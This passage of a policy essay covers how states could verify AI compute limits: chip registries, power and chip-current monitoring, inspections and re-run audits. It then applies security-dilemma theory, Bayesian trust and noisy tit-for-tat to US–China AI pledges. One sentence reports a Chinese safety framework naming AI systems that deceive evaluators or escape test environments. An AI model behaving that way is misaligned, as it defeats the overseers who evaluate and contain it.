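### Chip sales and registries

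Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, while developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Sales records and registries show how much computing power a rival could have, but not what the rival does with it.

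Paper records are an easy starting point, but they are unreliable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate document checks as relatively established but low in effectiveness. Many chips pass through distributors and small resellers around the world, and people can forge the documents. US export records also show cumulative shipments, not the chips at a site today. If a verifier compares these records with an honest company's inventory, the company will appear to be hiding chips it has resold or scrapped.

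A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers messages from servers at known locations. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel but highly effective. It reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a verifier could mistake an unplugged chip for a smuggled one.

### Satellites, electricity and inspections

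A state can study satellite images without its rival's permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, that such methods help states understand the broad shape of a rival's activities, including its investment in computing and power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, because locating a data centre does not show what it does.

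A rival can roughly estimate how many chips a site is running from its electricity use. If a site draws 150 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, the site is running 100,000 chips. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip the number is 125,000, and at 1.8 it is about 83,000. A rival that underestimates the power per chip will overestimate the number of chips, and may suspect a breach that would have been impossible with the real number.

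Inspectors can count the chips directly by comparing serial numbers with the declared inventory. Avellar and Grunewald consider this method established and highly effective, though invasive and expensive. Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. An honest site can also fail an inspection if its inventory list is out of date.

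### Why a busy data centre is ambiguous

Outsiders can't tell training from inference by a rival's chip count or electricity bill, because either workload can keep the same chips busy around the clock. This is why A mistook B's popular chatbot for a training run in the opening example.

Training and inference usually differ in how their power use varies over time. During pretraining, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as lasting about a second, with power use rising during the computation and falling during the exchange. Inference usually has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

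But some permitted inference is regular too. A bulk evaluation run overnight may repeat the same operations in sync, and so may servers that only process customers' prompts under steady load. Reinforcement learning can be mistaken for permitted inference, since much of it is inference. If the pledge permits small training runs, a power meter will detect their regular pattern as well, but it won't show whether a run will end at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

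### Sensors on chips and power lines

Researchers have begun to test how well sensors can tell these activities apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

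In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured one H200, but looked for any work that differed from what the operator had declared. Kimpson's monitor learned only from recordings of inference and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false alarm rate offers limited reassurance because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, and the monitor observed declared inference for less than half an hour. It raised no alarms in that time, but the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips and a separate sensor on each, so a verifier would have to combine the sensors' readings.

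Honest mistakes can also set off the monitor. A chatbot loads the chip differently when it reads a prompt than when it generates a reply. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. When the reference came from about four minutes of reply generation, the monitor flagged 29% of reply generation on other days. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, so Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation before any finding of guilt.

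Two detectors may also disagree about the same chip. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on the new recordings. One classified all prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. If A used the first version and B the second, they could keep disagreeing indefinitely about the same measurements.

A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of chip sensors. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute windows without a large run, or about three a day. Combining a day's windows cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% a day while still catching most disguised runs. If the verifier restarted the test every day, an honest site would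 have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a company with ten such sites would have a 97% chance.

These figures come from a simulation of a data centre, and the researchers wrote the inference part of the simulation themselves without checking it against real measurements. The chip experiments used real hardware, but only one chip at a time. Neither the simulation nor the experiments show what would happen at a site serving many models to millions of customers.

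### Re-running declared work

The verifier could instead ask the developer to account for its chips' time. The developer would keep a log of what every chip did and give the verifier digital fingerprints of the code, data and results. The verifier would later re-run randomly chosen entries in a data centre both sides trust and check that the results match. Once it has confirmed enough of the log, it can calculate whether a prohibited run could fit in the remaining chip time.

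The share of the log that the verifier must confirm depends on the size of the fleet. At the speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To rule out a 10²⁷ FLOP run, the verifier has to account for about a fifth of the chips' time. With a million chips, which perform ten times as much, that share rises to about 92%. An honest company that adds chips to serve more chatbot users therefore has to open a larger share of its activity to checking.

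Power measurements could help with this accounting. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record. According to Kimpson, that limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work.

Another source of evidence is a network tap, a device that records the data passing between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps to record activity and then checking random samples at a site disconnected from other networks. This would make it harder for a developer to invent a log afterwards.

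Re-running work can also produce false alarms. The same model may give slightly different outputs when it runs twice, because small rounding differences add up, and a crash can destroy part of an honest developer's log. Detection can also be delayed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes checks that catch prohibited work while it runs from audits that uncover false declarations afterwards. An audit that takes nine months may end after the rival has finished its model.

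The method is at the pilot stage. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a trial system for a single rack of H200s. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has set up servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and both the failures and the successes are published. Scher and Thiergart call the data centre that both sides would trust "a tall order".

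They think limiting the connections between chips is an especially promising way to tell workloads apart. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough to send answers to customers but not to exchange the results of a large training run. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the wiring but would not need to see the company's code. The limit would have to be strict, because DeepSeek trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800 chips despite their reduced connections.

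### Employees and intelligence services

A frontier training run involves many people, and any of them might report a breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff have similar strengths and weaknesses. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism and warns that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

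Employees can make honest mistakes about what they see. An engineer who sees 20,000 chips reserved for an unnamed project may report a secret training run when the project is a large evaluation. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, though they note that states could set up a scheme based on it comparatively quickly.

States already have intelligence agencies, which might learn of a hidden project from intercepted messages or a human source without the rival's consent. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute. An analyst who doesn't know the context can easily misread a fragment, such as a message about "the big run". The accuser may also withhold the evidence from the accused to protect its source, which makes a mistake hard to correct,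 whoever judges the case.

### Released models and the DeepSeek dispute

Outsiders can learn from finished models too, but Baker and colleagues point out that checking public products misses everything a developer keeps to itself. A model's behaviour also reveals little about how the developer trained it. If a rival's new model is surprisingly good, the rival may have used more compute than it admits or found a better algorithm.

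DeepSeek's V3 caused this disagreement. The company's December 2024 technical report stated that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report explicitly excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

Many people outside China did not believe that such a small run could explain the result. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips from that generation, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s and most of the others were versions Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

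Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's claim because the company had published the model. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the reported chip-hours, so they would have run at about a third of peak, which is plausible. But the token count was also DeepSeek's own figure, so the calculation shows only that the company's claims are consistent with each other. It depends on assumptions about efficiency, much as seismic estimates of a nuclear test's yield depend on assumptions about the rock.

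The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. DeepSeek had given the cost of one final training run, while its critics were estimating everything the company owned. Both figures could be right, since a fleet of 50,000 chips could in theory have done the reported 2.788 million chip-hours in under three days.

Later disclosures settled some of this. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from V3. DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had used 512 H800 chips and cost about $294,000, not including the cost of V3. It also acknowledged owning older A100 chips, which it had used in preparatory work. The referees could question the methods but did not inspect the data centres.

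The size and legality of the fleet remained in dispute. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek had made no pledge to limit its compute, so nobody had to decide whether to retaliate. If it had pledged to stay under, say, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, critics who inferred a huge hidden run from V3's quality would have accused it of a breach, while its own figures would have shown compliance.

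### How soon better evidence could exist

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features built into AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance largely independently of the others. The human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

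Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think developers could design and install devices outside the chips in perhaps several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and it would be hard to prove that they had no secret second purpose. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but point out that physical inspections can often replace missing technology if governments allow them.

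Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Harack and colleagues take a similar view of rules on training runs at present, but they think verification mainly requires money, equipment and political will, whereas Sacks treats it as impossible.

Some Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that the two countries can check. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first would include inspections, the second re-running declared work, and the third devices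 built into data centres. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. The think tank IFP also recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What an alarm is worth

The suspicion score described earlier gave mostly false alarms because cheating was rare, and even a much better method has this problem. Suppose a method catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags an honest rival 5% of the time. If the chance that the rival is cheating is again 5%, 1,000 checks produce 45 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so an alarm is right only 49% of the time. With monthly checks, an honest rival has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

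Independent layers can change this a lot, depending on how the parties combine them. The table assumes that all layers have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Breaches caught | False alarms per check | Chance that an alarm is right | At least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 90% | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Either of two layers | 99% | 10% | 35% | 71% |
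| Both of two layers | 81% | 0.25% | 94% | 3% |
| At least two of three layers | 97% | 0.7% | 88% | 8% |

If any single layer can trigger a response, adding a layer makes an honest rival more likely to face one. Requiring two layers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more breaches. Requiring two out of three to agree improves on a single layer in every column, but the third layer adds to the cost.

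The parties can also wait to use a second layer until the first has raised an alarm. The probability of a breach then rises from 49% to 94% if the second layer also raises an alarm, and falls to about 9% if it doesn't.

But layers are rarely fully independent. Suppose B starts a bulk inference service that repeats the same operations every second. A power meter on the building and a current sensor on the chips may both falsely indicate training. If the second layer repeats half of the first layer's false alarms, only 63% of double alarms are correct, and the chance of at least one false double alarm in a year rises from 3% to 26%. A therefore needs to confirm a power meter reading with evidence that can fail for a different reason, such as an inspection of the wiring or a re-run of the work that B says its chips were doing.

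## How governments read ambiguous moves by a rival

Two officials can read the same meter data and inspection reports and still disagree about what a rival is doing, because they hold different beliefs about its motives. If China connects another 100,000 chips to the grid, an American official who thinks Beijing fears falling behind will see a precaution, while a colleague who thinks Beijing wants to dominate will see the start of a breach. Scholars have studied this kind of disagreement since the early Cold War, usually in cases involving weapons.

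### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. A state that feels unsafe builds up its arms. Its neighbours can't be sure the arms are for defence, so they build up theirs, and the first state ends up no safer. The historian Herbert Butterfield added in *History and Human Relations* (1951) that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the fear it causes. It knows it means no harm, so it struggles to believe that the other side doesn't know this.

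*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with private citizens. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could seize German trade and colonies. The British often overlooked this threat to Germany. Their foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

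The dilemma can prevent cooperation even when neither side wants to exploit the other. Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which the hunters all prefer to catch a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to desert. A developer that would rather share restraint than hold a lead alone, as described earlier, is in the same position.

Officials may also overlook joint restraint. In 1903 a British army memo on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared three outcomes: Britain builds, Russia builds, or both build. It recommended that Britain build and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

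### Reassurance or firmness

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts grow. Scholars now call them the spiral model and the deterrence model, though Jervis wrote only of "deterrence", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.

In the spiral model, a government punishes or threatens a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival is frightened or angry and becomes more aggressive, so the government decides its first punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession and expects goodwill. The rival sees weakness, demands more, and may then ignore a serious warning because it no longer believes the government will stand firm.

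Suppose A and B are now governments with a reciprocal pledge, and B opens a large data centre that could be serving customers or training a prohibited model.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **Why B is building** | It fears A's lead | It wants to overtake A |
| **What A should do** | Reassure B and ask for an explanation | Threaten to end the pledge |
| **Result if A has misjudged B** | B gains time and expects more concessions | B sees the threat as proof of hostility and prepares to leave the pledge |

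The MIT notes list conditions that should affect A's choice. Firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it is probing whether anyone has noticed. Some aggressors don't see themselves that way, and threatening them may be more dangerous than conciliating them. Concessions are also riskier if they give the rival something that helps it take more later. Unlike an incident hotline, advanced chips may do this, since a state could use them to train a model that speeds up work on the next one.

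A can't tell from any of this which kind of rival it faces. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that American supporters of deterrence and their critics disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions, and much less about how international politics works. He also complained that the critics assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union wanted to preserve the status quo.

### Three ways to misread a rival

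Officials tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis expected this tendency to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in their theory. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who showed people some playing cards with the colours of the suits swapped. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

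Jervis did not consider this habit irrational. An official who abandoned a well-supported view at every odd report would never have a stable policy. He noted that Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted the evidence to his own hypothesis rather than examining each Nazi action with an open mind, and that Churchill's hypothesis happened to be right.

Officials also tend to see a rival as more "centralized, disciplined, and coordinated" than it is, an idea that a list from MIT OpenCourseWare credits to Jervis. Suppose B's safety ministry promises restraint in the same week that a provincial government subsidises a new data centre. B's officials may know that the two offices never spoke, but A's analysts are likely to see a plan to use the promise as cover for the construction.

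Finally, governments assume it is obvious that they mean no harm. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection would confirm Soviet guilt whether Moscow was planning an attack or feared one.

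An AI power could make the same mistake about its own computing capacity. If American officials are certain that their data centres threaten nobody, they will look for another reason that China is building more, and the easiest explanation is ambition.

### When offensive and defensive means look alike

Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can distinguish the means of attack from the means of defence. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

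| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive means look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

AI compute largely meets the condition that offensive and defensive means look alike. The same chips can serve customers or train a prohibited model, and a model that finds software flaws can help to repair or exploit them. Chips designed only for inference, or data centres wired so that large training runs are impractical, would make permitted and prohibited uses easier to tell apart. They would resemble fortifications, which Jervis calls the clearest defensive weapons because they cannot occupy another country's territory.

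Even when defensive weapons are easy to tell apart from offensive ones, they can help a state attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield. Strong protection against hacking might likewise make a state more willing to hack others.

It is harder to judge whether attack has the advantage in AI. The nearest equivalent to that advantage is the benefit of getting ahead. If a lead of a few months lets a state automate its research and pull away permanently, a rival that waits for clear evidence of a breach could respond too late to catch up, and the world is doubly dangerous. If followers can soon reproduce a leader's abilities with much less compute, as the estimates of catch-up progress suggest, a government can safely react slowly.

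Beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can do as much harm as the facts. European leaders before 1914 thought that attackers had a big advantage. Jervis argues that the technology favoured defenders, and that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood this. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. A government that believes this has little reason to wait for better evidence, even if a lead turns out to be temporary.

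### Trust as a probability

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the probability one state assigns to another being trustworthy. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a cooperative partner. Neither state knows which type the other is, so each starts with an estimate and updates it by Bayes' rule.

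In the simplest version, every trustworthy state that joins the pledge keeps it. Suppose A has the same payoffs as the developer that prefers shared restraint: 3 if both hold back, 2 if only A trains, 1 if both train, and 0 if only B trains. A should keep the pledge only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy.

Now B opens a data centre. Suppose an untrustworthy B would do this 90% of the time, and a trustworthy B 70% of the time, partly to serve customers and partly because it fears A. If A starts at 60%, its new estimate is:

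(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 54%

After B builds another data centre, the estimate falls to 48% and A leaves the pledge. The last column below shows the result if A assumes that B has no reason to fear A, and so thinks a trustworthy B would build a data centre only 30% of the time. These figures are illustrative.

| A's initial trust in B | After two data centres | After two, if A ignores B's fear |
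|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 14% |
| 30% | 21% | 5% |

Two governments can reason correctly from the same weak evidence and still reach very different conclusions if one started with more trust in the rival. If the less trusting government also overlooks the rival's fear, it will treat ordinary construction as strong evidence against the rival.

B's assurance that it is serving customers would not restore trust, because a trustworthy B and an untrustworthy B would both give it. A costly signal is an action that an untrustworthy state would be much less willing to take than a trustworthy one. If a trustworthy B would accept intrusive inspections 80% of the time and an untrustworthy B only 10%, acceptance raises A's trust from 48% to 88%.

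A signal that requires a large sacrifice can still fail, because an untrustworthy state might make that sacrifice for the chance to exploit its rival later. Kydd therefore examines what happens when two states cooperate on part of the stakes before the rest. The payoffs here are the same as before, except that an untrustworthy state gets 5 for training while the other holds back. Each side sees a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy, which is too low for a single, complete pledge to work.

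The sides now divide the pledge into two stages. Each side treats the other's restraint in the first stage as proof that it is trustworthy. If either side trains in the first stage, both train in the second. The table gives each type's average total payoff.

| Share of stakes in the first stage | Trustworthy state: hold back / train | Untrustworthy state: hold back / train | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
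| 30% | 1.62 / 1.12 | 2.18 / 1.48 | Both types hold back, so A learns nothing |
| 60% | 1.44 / 1.24 | 1.76 / 1.96 | Only the trustworthy type holds back |
| 90% | 1.26 / 1.36 | 1.34 / 2.44 | Both types train, so A learns nothing |

If the stakes in the first stage are small, an untrustworthy state cooperates and then cheats later, but if they are too large, a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. With these payoffs, once mutual trust falls below 20%, no way of dividing the stakes between stages distinguishes trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones.

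A six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic is probably a weak signal by this standard. An untrustworthy developer might also delay if it needed to improve its security or was waiting for chips. A developer would be more convincing if it gave up a large training run that rivals could see it was ready to start.

### Survey experiments in China and the United States

People who worry about the security dilemma often advise each side to imagine the other's point of view. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this advice in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. They compared how people in each country viewed the other and tested how taking the other side's perspective changed the policies that respondents preferred.

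They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed people's preferences, but often towards escalation. According to the abstract on the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. One plausible reason is that imagining the aims of a rival you already fear makes those aims more vivid.

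Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in an American defence monograph on competition with China. She considers perspective-taking necessary but warns that it can worsen conflict, because American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China and Chinese observers tend towards adversarial perceptions.

Quek and Mark Bell also ran surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023 to test ways of reducing the sense of threat. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This gives some reason to doubt that inference-only chips would calm a suspicious public, though a survey prompt is much weaker than years of successful inspections.

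Officials, not ordinary respondents, decide whether to leave a pledge, but Kertzer's review of 162 paired experimental treatments found that scholars overstate the differences between how elites and the public make decisions. Deciding as a group may not help officials either. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), an experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their views less in response to new information. Deciding quickly could make matters worse, because Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful analysis tends towards diplomacy.

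### Reactions to the slowdown proposal in 2026

Amodei's September proposal to pace AI development was an ambiguous move that China had to interpret. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

This reading has some basis. Amodei combined the slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says Beijing is likely to assess the safety benefits and competitive consequences of such a package. Amodei may sincerely see chip controls as protection against a dangerous authoritarian lead, but to Beijing they are a direct loss of security, as the spiral model would predict.

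But the newspaper also treated an American executive's essay as Washington's strategy. The US government had adopted export controls but not a slowdown, which Trump rejected. American readers could make the same mistake by taking the Global Times as a complete statement of Beijing's position. When Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the proposal on 14 September, its spokesman criticised threat narratives and "vicious competition". Zhao considers this a response to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular mechanism for slowing down.

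After his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By "they" he may have meant China or the Americans calling for a slowdown. If he meant China, he and a Chinese state newspaper had each described a slowdown as the other country's way of winning.

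Under the deterrence model, Trump was right to refuse because a rival that is behind gains from any pause by the leader, but under the spiral model, his refusal gives China another reason to hurry. Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials share the underlying safety concerns. The Indian Express reports that a Chinese standards committee's safety framework names AI systems that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments. However, the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to monitor training.

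Trump put the American lead in AI at a year or more. Jervis argues that states can more easily trust others if they can survive being cheated, so this lead should allow Washington to be patient. But feeling powerful may make officials less patient. *The Damocles Delusion* found that in American government documents from the Cold War, a sense of American power went with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

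### Rivals who really are aggressive

The main objection to the spiral model, which Jervis himself raises, is that some rivals do want to dominate. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that unnecessary fear causes wars, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but with Hitler in power it "helped destroy Europe". Kydd also considers suspicion more often well founded than the spiral model implies. He argues that when states learn from each other's behaviour, their beliefs become more accurate more often than less, and that Western mistrust of Stalin was probably justified.

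A rival that acts out of fear can still be dangerous. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by misperception from those that arise when states knowingly threaten others to protect themselves. Better communication may end a misunderstanding, but it won't help much if both governments already understand each other and each still believes it needs the more powerful model to be safe.

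A government can look for conduct that a frightened rival and an aggressive one would find unequally attractive.

| Test | More likely if the rival is afraid | More likely if the rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its training for a period, without giving up its ability to respond | B matches the limit | B speeds up or demands more |
| A offers inspections on equal terms | B accepts, or proposes ways to protect its secrets | B rejects every version |
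| A investigates an unexplained data centre | B can show customers or permitted research | B has hidden capacity with no plausible permitted use |
| A removes a specific threat, such as a planned larger run | B cancels the project it had justified by that threat | B continues and finds a new justification |

No single result would settle the question. A frightened state may refuse inspectors because it thinks they are spies, and an aggressor may accept a restriction that barely limits it in order to gain time. In 1939 Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more arms when nobody could attack it successfully. Jervis uses this example to show how states infer a rival's aims from weapons beyond what its defence requires. He warns that these inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

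The order of events can help officials judge a rival's motives. If B expands only after A does, fear is a better explanation than if B expands while A is holding back. Officials should also write down beforehand what conduct would change their minds. If American officials would regard China's refusal of inspections as proof of cheating and its acceptance as a trick, they cannot learn anything from its response.

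Testing a rival takes time, and some governments have more of it than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island, while Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on its borders. If the United States leads in AI by as much as Trump claims, it is closer to Britain's position and has time to test an ambiguous Chinese move before responding. China has less room for error, so it is more likely to react quickly to an ambiguous American move.

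## What errors do to tit-for-tat

A government that follows tit-for-tat copies its rival's last observed move, even if it has misread that move. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to both of the tournaments Axelrod held around 1980, which had 14 and 63 entries, and it won both. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random.

Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates promptly, returns to cooperation when the opponent does, doesn't try to outscore the opponent, and is easy to understand (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and most of the other wins went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much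 like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

Those routines were of little use in Axelrod's error-free tournament, where most programs were cooperative, but they become much more useful once players can make mistakes.

### How misreading erodes cooperation

Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat, and each misreads the other's move with probability *e* in every round. Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates in one round. The other player will cooperate in the next round if it correctly reads a cooperative move or misreads a defection:

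next *p* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If *p* is one half, it stays at one half. Otherwise, its distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e* each round. Both players begin by cooperating, so after *t* rounds:

*p* = 1/2 + 1/2 (1 − 2*e*)ᵗ

Cooperation therefore falls towards one half however rare the errors are, and the error rate only determines how fast. Half of the fall takes about 34 rounds if *e* is 1%, about 7 if it is 5%, and less than two at the 16% error rate from the earlier suspicion-score example.

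| Error rate | Cooperation after 4 rounds | After 12 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 89% | 72% |
| 5% | 83% | 64% | 51% |
| 16% | 61% | 50% | 50% |

With quarterly reviews, 12 rounds take three years. Cooperation settles at exactly one half only because false alarms and missed breaches are equally common here. If false alarms are more common, it settles lower.

In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally likely, so each player's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation. Two players who each chose moves by tossing a coin would get the same average.

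### One false alarm between two honest parties

Cooperation erodes because a single mistake sets off repeated retaliation. In this example, A and B both intend to keep the pledge, but A misreads B's conduct once, in the first review.

| Review | A | B | How the other side's move looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | A wrongly sees a breach by B |
| 2 | Trains | Holds back | B sees an unprovoked breach by A |
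| 3 | Holds back | Trains | A sees another breach by B |
| 4 | Trains | Holds back | B sees another breach by A |

The pattern then repeats. Each side alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Both have followed their rule exactly, but A believes that B broke the pledge in the first review, while B knows that it complied and saw A break the pledge in the second.

A second misreading can end the echo or make it worse. If B mistakes A's breach in review 2 for compliance, both sides hold back in review 3 and cooperation resumes. If A mistakes B's restraint in review 2 for a breach, both sides train in review 3 and keep training until one of them makes another mistake. *Include noise*, a documentation page for the Axelrod-Python software library, which simulates these games, shows an example in which one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation. Four rounds later,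 the players fall into continuous mutual defection.

Two honest parties to a pledge who both follow tit-for-tat can thus return to full cooperation after a false alarm only if one of them fails to notice a real breach.

### Forgiving some alarms

A player using generous tit-for-tat follows the original strategy, except that they still cooperate with some probability *g* after an apparent defection. A higher *g* stops echoes of retaliation sooner, but if it is too high, cheating becomes profitable. Molander studied this trade-off in *The optimal level of generosity in a selfish, uncertain environment* (1985). Nowak and Sigmund found in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992) that simulated evolution could lead from tit-for-tat to the generous version.

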